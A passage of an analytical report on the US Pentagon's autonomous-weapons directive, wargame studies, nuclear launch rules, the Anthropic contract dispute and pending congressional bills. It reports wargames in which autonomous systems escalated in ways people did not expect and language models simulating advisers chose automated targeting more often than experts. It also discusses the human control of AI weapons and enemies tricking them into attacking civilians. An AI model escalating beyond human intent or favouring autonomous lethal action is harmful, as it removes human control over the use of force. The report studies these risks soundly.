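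Fukuda, writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, gives an account of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. The United States and Japan held a naval exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
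3. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard.
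6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signs that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Wong said the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The first human deaths "really raised the temperature", although her team had wondered whether robots might simply destroy one another without anyone caring.

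Fukuda's account only partly supports the idea of a flash war. Much of the escalation came from misunderstanding, as with the puzzling one-ship blockade, and from the players' willingness to attack machines because no one was aboard. Humans made the decision to sink the submarine, which caused the first deaths. The game is better evidence that uncrewed weapons can lead people into a war by small steps than that machines will fight one before anybody notices.

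The game also counts against Horowitz's claim that leaders avoid tying their hands, because players used different autonomy settings to signal resolve, in effect warning their opponents that a machine might fire. According to Fukuda, the United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at risk, which RAND considered the less escalatory combination, but their restraint left China to decide when to escalate. A government that lost that way might be less cautious the next time.

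The directive would have had little effect on the American side's most important moves. It doesn't apply to cyberattacks, and it exempts supervised missile defences on crewed ships from senior review. The rules of engagement and political leaders govern a human decision to sink a submarine.

This was one exploratory game, and another group of players might have made peace after the third move. RAND also assumed that every country would have plenty of autonomous weapons, so the game can't show whether militaries would hold back from building them. RAND recommended running more games and evaluating whether new weapons and the plans for using them could escalate a conflict. The Pentagon could add a finding on escalation to the senior review, although weapons exempt from that review would still not be evaluated this way.

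### How people respond when an AI weapon misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer experiment with many more players. In it, 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. An American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation.

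In the first move, each team recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second move, the teams were told that the president had used the weapon, regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. They then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

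The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on the teams' choices, but China's attitude did. This is some evidence against the reluctance argument, which implies that experts would control a less reliable weapon more tightly. It doesn't refute the argument, because with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

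The results of the second move are also fairly discouraging. Among teams that had first chosen de-escalatory actions, the estimated chance of choosing aggressive ones after the misfire was 65% (margin of error 50% to 78%). For teams that had started aggressively, it was 94%. But every team faced a misfire by an AI weapon, so the experiment can't show whether people would have reacted differently if a sailor had fired by mistake.

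Lamparth and colleagues also had OpenAI's language models simulate the teams. The models matched the human teams on about half of the possible actions. Among the differences, GPT-4 and GPT-4o selected automated targeting for the AI weapon more often than the human teams did. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the results. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not share these tendencies. The experiment still illustrates the risk that a program that advises on a crisis can affect the decision without being a weapon, a risk the directive leaves largely to other policies.

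### Nuclear launch

The directive's 2023 text has no special rule for nuclear weapons. The stricter standard comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing" or carrying out the president's decision. The commitment therefore covers some work done before the decision, such as warning of an attack.

In 2016 the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said that the Air Force planned to have a crew aboard the new B-21, and that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Russia has been less cautious, at least in its announcements. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear weapon, though Horowitz notes that people dispute how close it is to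 deployment.

The posture review is executive policy, so a later administration can replace it. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed the *AI Guardrails Act*, which would ban by statute the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office says the decision to launch should remain solely with the president. The proposal suggests that existing law has no equally explicit ban.

A person in the loop is a safeguard only if that person is prepared to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. An officer who had come to rely on a usually accurate AI system might be less inclined to doubt it.

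A rule about launch decisions also would not prevent a conventional flash war from putting pressure on nuclear forces. Horowitz writes that a government that fears losing a very fast conventional war may decide in advance to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or give local commanders authority to fire them. He also says there is reason to doubt this, because nuclear war plans already allow for rapid defeat in a conventional war. If the danger is real, the exchange between the two boats could matter even though neither carries a nuclear weapon, because each government might afterwards give its leaders less time to decide whether to launch.

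## Is the directive a prohibition or a procedure?

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of weapon. Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported on the day of the directive's release. A drone that searches for individual soldiers and kills them without an operator's help and one that searches for empty radar trucks would both need senior review, and the three officials may approve either.

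The Department of Defense's 2023 text forbids some conduct, but most of these rules set conditions on autonomous weapons rather than banning them. For example, a military service may not formally develop or field a non-exempt autonomous weapon without approval or a waiver. The services may support only weapons that are lawful and meet the directive's standards.

The difference between a prohibition and a procedure matters less to people who can't approve a weapon themselves. To a colonel running a drone programme, a weapon that needs six signatures from much more senior officials may as well be forbidden, while those officials see the directive as a procedure for deciding whether to approve it. This may be one reason people have described the directive in opposite ways.

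### From "moratorium" to permission

Human Rights Watch at first welcomed the 2012 directive as a temporary requirement to keep a human in the loop when using lethal force. Its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called the directive "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons", though one that officials could waive.

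The two organisations based this reading on the 2012 text, which listed three classes of permitted use. The only class open to unsupervised autonomous weapons was non-lethal force against materiel targets. They took the list as the rule and the senior review in the directive's next paragraph as a way of waiving it. They called the Deputy Secretary's power to skip the review in an emergency "a loophole within this loophole", and they took the directive's ten-year expiry date as the maximum length of the moratorium.

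Kahn later wrote that Human Rights Watch had mischaracterised the policy, which she said placed no restrictions on development or use, and that all the department's directives had an expiry date. She is right about the date and right that there was no ban, but needing the approval of three very senior officials, twice, is a restriction. In any particular case, "forbidden unless approved" and "allowed if approved" lead to the same result. The clearer mistake was to think that the directive required a human in the loop.

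Some other critics were less hopeful from the start. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote within a week of the directive's signing that it looked at first glance like a "stony rejection" of a ban. That month Duck of Minerva (2012), an international relations blog, noted that the directive required only supervised weapons to let a person intervene. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), in *US killer robot policy*, complained that the policy had been widely mistaken for a cautious one.

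By 2023 Human Rights Watch had come to much the same view, objecting that the directive did not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon. Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic warned that the directive could even make developing them easier. The new wording partly explains the change. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the drafters wanted the exemptions to read as exemptions from review, "rather than a list of what you can or can't do". But Human Rights Watch also thought the revision had kept the basic structure, so it was now describing as permission much the same arrangement it had once called a moratorium. Its standard of comparison had also changed, because in 2012 no other country had published such a policy, while by 2023 more than 70 countries wanted a treaty containing prohibitions.

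### Reviewers who may want the weapon

All three reviewers work for the department that would use the weapon, and some have a direct interest in autonomy. For instance, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons and also reviews those weapons before formal development.

At a public event transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz said the Pentagon's policy branch wanted a stronger role in speeding up the adoption of new technology, so it created the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives the requests for review. He described the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's organisation, which has a seat on the working group, as in charge of accelerating the adoption of AI. Some of the people who organise the review therefore have the job of getting such technology into service.

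The under secretaries have since come under more pressure from above. Hegseth, the Secretary to whom they report, has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for it. An under secretary who refused to approve a weapon intended for that command would be obstructing one of Hegseth's projects.

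Horowitz answers that no one has a stronger interest in American weapons working than the Department of Defense, and that an unpredictable weapon is useless to it. This is a good reason to expect the reviewers to reject a drone that often hits the wrong target, but it gives them no reason to reject one that reliably finds and kills enemy soldiers, which many campaigners would ban however well it worked. Requiring three people from outside the service to agree is still a much better check than leaving the decision to the service. The department's General Counsel and its operational test director probably have less of a stake in any particular weapon, but neither has a vote.

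### Secret decisions and no outside enforcer

The 2023 directive does not require the Pentagon to publish the reviewers' decisions, and the Pentagon has declined to say whether it has made any. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want the reviews to be transparent so that outsiders can monitor the policy and hold officials to account.

Secrecy weakens a procedure more than it weakens a prohibition. If the United States had banned unsupervised weapons that attack people, proof that one was in service would show that someone had broken the rule. Under the directive, the same proof would not establish a violation, because the three officials might have approved the weapon or the Deputy Secretary might have waived the review, and an outsider could not tell whether either had happened.

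In July 2026 Just Security inferred from a "natural reading" of the directive that the US military did not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons. It knew of no reports to the contrary, but noted that the Pentagon had never directly said so. The inference is doubtful, because the directive sets out how officials can authorise such weapons, not whether they have done so.

Congress can see more than the public through annual reports, which the Congressional Research Service lists as continuing through 2029. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) recommends reporting that is as public as possible and assesses how the weapons perform in use. A record of mistaken attacks would help outsiders judge whether reviewers were right to approve a weapon, but an enemy could also learn from it.

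Critics are right that the directive gives outsiders no right to inspect a weapon, make a complaint or appeal against an approval. If the Army wrongly classified a loitering munition as semi-autonomous and so never submitted it for review, senior officials could correct the mistake, and the Pentagon's Inspector General could presumably investigate it. But the directive gives a foreign government or an injured civilian no way to challenge it. This lack of outside recourse doesn't settle whether the directive is a prohibition, because some international bans have no enforcer either.

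### A waiver with no end date

Scharre describes the waiver for urgent military need as an "escape clause" from the whole approval process. A waiver has no time limit, can cover any number of weapons, and doesn't require officials to carry out the review later.

The directive's waiver for urgent military need could matter most after the emergency. Suppose an admiral gets 50 drones under a waiver and the Navy wants to keep them when the war ends. The directive requires approval *before* fielding, so the Navy could argue that drones already in the fleet don't need it. A Pentagon lawyer might reply that the waiver ended when the urgent need did, but the text supports neither side. A clause ending every waiver after six months would settle the question without slowing the response to a crisis.

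### Other agencies and foreign buyers

Human Rights Watch and the clinic point out that because the directive covers only the Department of Defense, the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, including for policing and border control. In 2013 they thought it unclear whether the Central Intelligence Agency could pay for its own autonomous weapons. If the agency borrowed a drone that the Air Force had fielded in the normal way, the drone would at least have passed the Pentagon's tests, but the directive would not require tests or a review for a drone the agency bought directly from the manufacturer.

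The criticism is correct, but its practical importance is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's evidence concerns the agency's use of armed drones, not autonomous ones. Other laws also limit how police and border officers may use force. Still, the directive is not a national policy on these weapons.

Exports go through the Pentagon's ordinary procedures for releasing technology to foreign governments. The Under Secretary for Policy, one of the senior reviewers, approves the department's position on each sale and so can object to it. But the 2023 text gives no criteria for refusing a sale because of a weapon's autonomy, and it does not require the buyer to follow the American limits on time and area or to train its operators to the same standard. Human Rights Watch warned in 2013 that an abusive leader could use such weapons against the population without fearing that soldiers might mutiny.

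There may be another gap. An American company that built an autonomous drone solely for a foreign army, without Pentagon involvement, would apparently not need the senior review. Export officials could still block the sale, but under rules the directive doesn't change.

### What the defenders say

Defenders of the directive, including Horowitz, answer that the law of war already prohibits the worst weapons and that the legal review would stop them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* adds that the reviewing lawyers can specify corrections a weapon needs to pass. A lawyer might require a narrower set of targets. On this view, a ban would either repeat existing law or forbid weapons that forces could use lawfully.

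That answers only part of the case for a ban. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), responding to that case in *Out of the Loop*, report that Human Rights Watch argued both that these weapons could not meet legal standards and that they would undermine safeguards outside the law. One such non-legal safeguard is a soldier's reluctance to fire on a crowd, and a weapon without it could still pass a legal review. Human Rights Watch also called on nations to agree that a human being should make any decision to use lethal force against another. This proposal is for a new rule, so pointing out that current law has no such rule does not rebut it.

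Another defence is that a demanding review can stop the same weapons as a ban while still allowing good ones. Gregory Allen called the review incredibly rigorous in CSIS's 2022 *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He thought perhaps the strongest proof was that no part of the department had even tried to pass it. The review might even become a ban by accident, since Allen warned that the barrier could become insurmountable if engineers had to repeat the review whenever they retrained a weapon's software.

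It is weak proof, however, because the services may have had other reasons for not attempting it. Horowitz's descriptions of the process also differ. In office, he called getting the approvals "a huge bureaucratic lift". A year later, after leaving, he wrote that the requirements put no undue burden on a service and amounted to a simple checklist. Both may be true, because even ordinary questions can take a lot of work when the answers have to satisfy several of the most senior people in the Pentagon. But if the checklist is easy to meet, the review is less like a ban.

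For now, the review might have much the same effect as a ban on some weapons. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine a service proving that a weapon can accurately attack ships or aircraft than proving that it can attack individual people, let alone judge whether a person is a combatant. If so, a careful reviewer would refuse most weapons that target individuals today. A ban would stay in force until someone openly repealed it, but the reviewer could start approving these weapons once the software improved, without any change in the rules and perhaps without the public knowing.

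The remaining defence is that a ban would rule out weapons that save lives. The Phalanx gun has protected Navy ships in the Red Sea from missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The US government also argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Kahn adds that outright bans may not cover the most common military uses of autonomy, which would leave loopholes for states that want to pursue them anyway.

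Human Rights Watch has never proposed banning everything that meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, though the Phalanx is a good argument against such a ban. In 2013 the group described defences like the Phalanx as "automatic" rather than autonomous and left them out of its proposed ban. Ten years later it accepted that exempting them from the senior review might be legitimate. It now wants to prohibit weapons that by their nature work without meaningful human control, as well as those that target people, and to regulate the rest. A gun that shoots down missiles under a crew's supervision could therefore stay in service.

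The accuracy argument is harder for campaigners to answer. An army might have a munition that attacks armoured vehicles after jamming has cut its radio link, and trials might show that it hits fewer civilian vehicles than artillery does. A strict reading of meaningful human control could still rule it out. The army would then fall back on artillery, and more civilians might die. So far the defenders have offered this mainly as a possibility. A ban limited to weapons that target people would also avoid most of the problem, since it might not apply to a munition that targets vehicles.

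### Did people mistake it for a ban?

The directive may have held back more weapons than its text required, because some officials thought it was a ban. Allen's best example is Colonel Marc Pelini, who helped decide what counter-drone weapons the military needed as head of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office. In February 2021 Pelini said that existing policy did not allow a human to be out of the loop, and that someone had to authorise each engagement at some point. He apparently believed that he could not ask for supervised automatic defences, although the drafters had expressly exempted them from senior review.

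Allen's other example is less clear. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal effects against people, and that this was "well within our current policies". Allen took this as a misreading of the directive. But Murray may have meant only that the policy allowed him to be this strict, in which case he was right. If many officers shared his preference, they would have avoided weapons that could kill people without a human in the decision, even after reading the directive correctly.

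Kahn and Horowitz report the same confusion more generally. In 2025, two years after the revision, Horowitz argued that such myths were still creating "imaginary — and then real — barriers". An imaginary rule can become a real barrier if an officer leaves a feature out of a specification because of it and engineers therefore don't build that feature.

This evidence makes it quite likely that the misunderstanding was common, but it is a weaker guide to how many weapons the misunderstanding prevented. Horowitz, Kahn and Allen all wanted the Pentagon to understand the directive better, and Horowitz wanted it to adopt autonomy faster, so they had reason to emphasise the problem. None of them names a weapon that a service abandoned because of the misunderstanding. The evidence about companies is even thinner. Just Security observes that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win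 contracts, so a firm whose customers were nervous about the word "autonomous" might have changed how it marketed a drone without changing the drone itself.

Even if the mistaken belief that the directive prohibits autonomous weapons had a large effect, it was a poor substitute for a prohibition. It may have discouraged drone defences, which few campaigners object to, while doing nothing to stop an official who had read the directive properly. It also restrained people only while they stayed confused, and Horowitz has urged the Pentagon to tell its staff more clearly that the policy does not prohibit these weapons.

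### The ban on blinding lasers

The international ban on blinding lasers is an example of a real prohibition. It forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted it in 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons, and the United States joined it in 2009.

| | Blinding-laser protocol | 2023 text of the directive |
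|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No use of lasers designed to blind people permanently | No development or fielding of non-exempt autonomous weapons without approval |
| Who can allow an exception | Nobody | Three officials by approving the weapon, or the Deputy Secretary by waiver |
| Who has to obey | Every state that has joined, including its intelligence agencies | The Department of Defense |
| Exports | No transfers to anyone | Ordinary procedures |
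| Development and production | No rule | Senior review before formal development |
| Outside inspection | None | None |

The directive is stricter than the protocol in one way, since it has officials examine a weapon before formal development. A state could build blinding lasers and keep them in a warehouse without breaking the protocol. The protocol also depends on what a weapon's designers intended, as the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons does. The ban doesn't cover lasers that blind someone by accident during lawful use against, say, a tank's optical sights. A dishonest government could claim that its laser was meant only for such targets, and no inspector would have the right to check.

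The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is a prohibition because it names a kind of weapon and gives no official the power to permit its use, even through a waiver for urgent military need. It also defines permanent blindness fairly precisely, as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. The directive has no such definition of appropriate human judgment.

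Lasers built to blind people were easier to ban than autonomous weapons would be, because they were a narrow category and armies could give them up while keeping the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy is a feature of many weapons, including some that navies have relied on for decades, so a ban would need to be much more selective.

The Pentagon would not necessarily need a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons. In 1995 it announced a policy against using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before states adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons. It could add a sentence to Directive 3000.09 forbidding autonomous weapons designed to target people, with no route to approval and no waiver. A later secretary could delete the sentence, but until then that part of the directive would be a prohibition. The drafters would still have to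 decide whether a drone that attacks an occupied truck is targeting the truck or the people inside it.

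## Who can change the directive, and would a law bind more firmly?

The Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the president can order them to do so, as President Trump did on 5 June 2026 in the White House memorandum NSPM-11. Congress can override the directive by passing a law. So far it has used three annual defence acts to demand information about the directive. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would make much of the directive's content law.

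### Has the update appeared?

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue the update. No new version appears to have become public by 5 December.

Hegseth may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum does not require him to publish the update. It also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues by the same date. The Pentagon has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so if he acted on time, some members of Congress should have known by early October, but that briefing can be closed to the public. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

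### What the president asked for

In one sentence, the order requires the update to take account of AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities", make sure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy on AI. That policy is to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source products, make sure that they work, and hold commanders accountable.

These aims could support quite different revisions. Officials could cite the instruction to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" against the senior review, or defend the review by citing the requirements that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and that agencies test it rigorously.

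NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so Hegseth could drop it without contradicting the president's memorandum. The nearest equivalent is "controllability", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. If the Pentagon applied that definition to every weapon in flight, the new rule would be stricter than the 2023 text, because nobody can monitor a drone after jamming has cut its radio link. The definition more likely refers to an AI system over its whole working life, in which case engineers could satisfy it by correcting the drone's software between missions.

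NSPM-11 also requires a review of the directive every year. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, though the 2012 version did require officials to certify it as current within five years. Annual review should help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives officials a regular opportunity to loosen them. It may also make engineers' work harder, because a weapon that spends three years in development could go through its first and second reviews under different versions of the rules.

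A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hurried revision. Like many critics, Gallego (2026) feared friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also made the less familiar argument that an enemy would have a motive to trick an autonomous weapon into killing civilians in an allied country. American forces depend on foreign governments for bases and for permission to fly through their airspace, and the allied government might withdraw its permission after such an attack.

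This is a good argument because it appeals to the Pentagon's own interests. The 2023 text requires tests against enemies who take countermeasures, but testers would naturally imagine an enemy protecting its own tanks, not one trying to get an American drone to bomb a friendly village. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this possibility, how regularly it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He gave Hegseth two weeks to answer.

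### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

By then the directive had become part of a dispute over who may set limits on military AI. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today. In a strategy memo that day, he called for speed and for accepting that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

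Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with the company, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. OpenAI soon signed a deal that accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

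The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how the armed forces fight. In a statement to NOTUS, the department placed responsibility for using AI lawfully on "the human operator and the chain of command", rather than on the software. If a company could withdraw its model during a war, it would have a veto over military operations that voters had not given it. NSPM-11 later addressed this concern by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

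The case for Anthropic begins with a company's general right to decide what it sells and for what purpose. Its engineers may also know more than a commander about how its models fail. And when a company refuses a use during contract negotiations, rather than switching off a system during a battle, the Pentagon has time to find another supplier, as it did.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest once soldiers depend on a system, and Anthropic's is strongest before they do. The government went well beyond choosing another supplier by trying to stop defence contractors from working with Anthropic. Arms Control Today calls the measures unprecedented and coercive. But a company's refusal gives the public weak protection, because it restrains the Pentagon only until a competitor accepts the terms, and the company can change its mind without asking anybody.

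The Pentagon also told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that a person approves each target, which the directive does not require. If the military already operates that way, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons. Officials may have meant only that a human always decides to deploy the weapon, which would be consistent with the directive but would not address Anthropic's concern.

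Human Rights Watch also warned that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. This probably overstates the memo's effect, since leaving out a phrase does not necessarily repeal the directive that contains it. The Pentagon continued to cite the directive as its policy, and Trump ordered an update to it five months later.

### What does OpenAI's contract protect?

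The reported clause on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's agreement applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Congress has not yet set a general standard for human involvement in autonomous weapons, so much of the clause's effect depends on department policy, above all Directive 3000.09.

If the clause in OpenAI's contract means policy as it stands on the day of use, Hegseth could weaken the clause by revising the directive, without OpenAI's consent. If it means policy as it stood when the parties signed, OpenAI's system would remain under the 2023 rules even if the department abandoned them elsewhere. But those rules let senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets, so even the more protective reading would mostly preserve an approval procedure. OpenAI would also have to find out about a breach before it could object, which might be difficult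 if the Pentagon had classified the operation.

A contract that permits "any lawful use" of a model might permit a use that breaks the directive, because a department directive is not a statute. An officer who ignores the directive may face discipline, but breaking it does not by itself break the law. If Congress made the same rule a statute, a use that broke it would fall outside every "any lawful use" contract at once, without any company having to renegotiate or risk angering the government by refusing. This is one of the better practical arguments for legislation, and it applies whichever company supplies the model.

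### What Congress already requires

The laws that Congress has passed so far leave the Pentagon's rules alone and require it to report what it does with them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, trace how the duties have built up:

- The 2024 NDAA requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, with a description of the change and the reasons for it.
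- The 2025 NDAA requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.
- The 2026 NDAA requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. An unclassified notice makes it easier for the committees to discuss a waiver in public, but the law only requires the Pentagon to notify the committees.

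All three duties apply after the Pentagon has acted. If the Deputy Secretary waives the review for 50 drones on 1 March, the Pentagon can send them to war that week and inform Congress on 31 March. Lawmakers can then hold a hearing or cut off funding, but these provisions give them no power to stop the waiver.

The 2026 act also does not require a second notice if the first gives an expected duration of six months and the Deputy Secretary then extends the waiver for three years. Basumallik and colleagues add that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports either. They recommend that Congress require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. This small change would address one of the directive's more obvious weaknesses.

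The administration's own NSPM-11 shows that such limits are practical. It lets agencies make exceptions to keep working with a company that has repeatedly defied the memorandum's policies, but each exception can last no longer than a year, and the agency head must report it to the White House within 30 days. The 2023 directive sets no time limit on fielding an autonomous weapon that has not been reviewed.

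Even when Congress passes a law, outsiders can't always tell whether the Pentagon has obeyed it. The 2026 NDAA also ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee's work must include a strategy for keeping appropriate human decision-making. Its chairs are the Deputy Secretary, who grants waivers of the senior review, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in that review. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee had been set up. They point out that the act does not require an announcement, so the committee may well exist. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

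### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 NDAA would regulate the weapons themselves. As Arms Control Today describes it, the bill would require autonomous weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene in or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give the people controlling them enough data to monitor them
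- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with the law, the rules of engagement and department policy

The bill would also create a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A shared record would have made the pattern of Patriot's errors harder to overlook, though it would not have forced the Army to correct the known fault before 2003. Near misses are worth including because engineers can learn as much from a weapon that almost fires at the wrong aircraft as from one that does.

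The bill would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. An AI system could still recommend which cities or missile silos to strike.

In its text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and the Republican majority accepted the provisions as part of the original draft. The committee's leaders reported the whole defence bill to the Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's table of contents lists separate sections on autonomous weapons policy and on human oversight of the use of force.

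The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version, which would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, compared with the 90 days in NSPM-11, and leave more of the content to the department. But the new policy would have to include procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Madeline Field, July 2026) interprets both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after a year of public disagreements with Congress over the war in Iran and the firing of military leaders.

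The House and Senate were negotiating the final act that month, and Basumallik and colleagues warned that its text might differ substantially from both versions. Congress often finishes the act in December. If the two chambers do not agree before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

### How one bill would change the rules

Much of the committee's text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee changed the bill and added material from other proposals, so its text may not include all the details below. They are still worth studying because the bill repeats whole sentences from the directive but changes the text around them.

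| Subject | 2023 text | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves | Three officials at each stage | One under secretary, who consults the Vice Chairman before fielding |
| Stopping a weapon that misbehaves | No general duty to let operators intervene during an attack | Operators must keep a way to disengage or deactivate it |
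| How long an approval lasts | No fixed limit | Three years |
| Supervised defences | Exempt only from senior review | Also exempt from the bill's rules on judgment and testing |
| Autonomous jammers | Exempt from senior review | No specific exemption |
| Cyber capabilities | Outside the directive | Exempt only if reasonably judged non-lethal |
| Emergencies | Deputy Secretary can waive the whole review | Waiver covers only an updated legal review |

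The bill's three-year limit on approvals is a clear improvement. Under the 2023 text, a change in the enemy's tactics does not trigger a new review unless somebody also modifies the weapon. With the limit, the approval would expire even if nobody had modified the weapon, and the reviewer would have to reassess how well it worked in its new surroundings.

The change in reviewers would weaken the review. The bill would give the decision to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman would lose the power to refuse a weapon, and the Vice Chairman would only advise before fielding. Arms Control Today describes the committee's text as codifying the existing review, so the committee may have kept the other officials. If it did not, the law would make the review harder to abolish, but weapons would pass it more easily.

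The committee's wider defence bill would also create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. A Senate staffer told reporters that the command would have some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). That would give people who want to use these weapons a role in testing them, but not the power to approve them. Hegseth's own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command does not appear to change who conducts the senior review.

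The Coons–Reed bill's exemptions are in one way much broader than the directive's. The 2023 directive exempts a ship's automatic gun only from senior review, while the bill exempts such a gun from all of the bill's own requirements for review, human judgment and testing. The directive's requirements would still apply to the gun for as long as a secretary kept the directive. A general prohibition on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would remain, and so would the ordinary law of war.

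The bill also copies the directive's exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and like the directive, it doesn't limit the exemption to time-critical or saturation attacks. The armed boat that fires automatically at a slow photography drone would still be exempt from the review. A Deputy Secretary could now correct that omission quickly by amending the directive. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could still set a stricter rule for itself, but only Congress could remove the exemption from the statute.

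### A definition that measures something else

The Coons–Reed bill attempts to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which neither version of the directive does. It sets two levels for autonomous weapons. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate or high risk.

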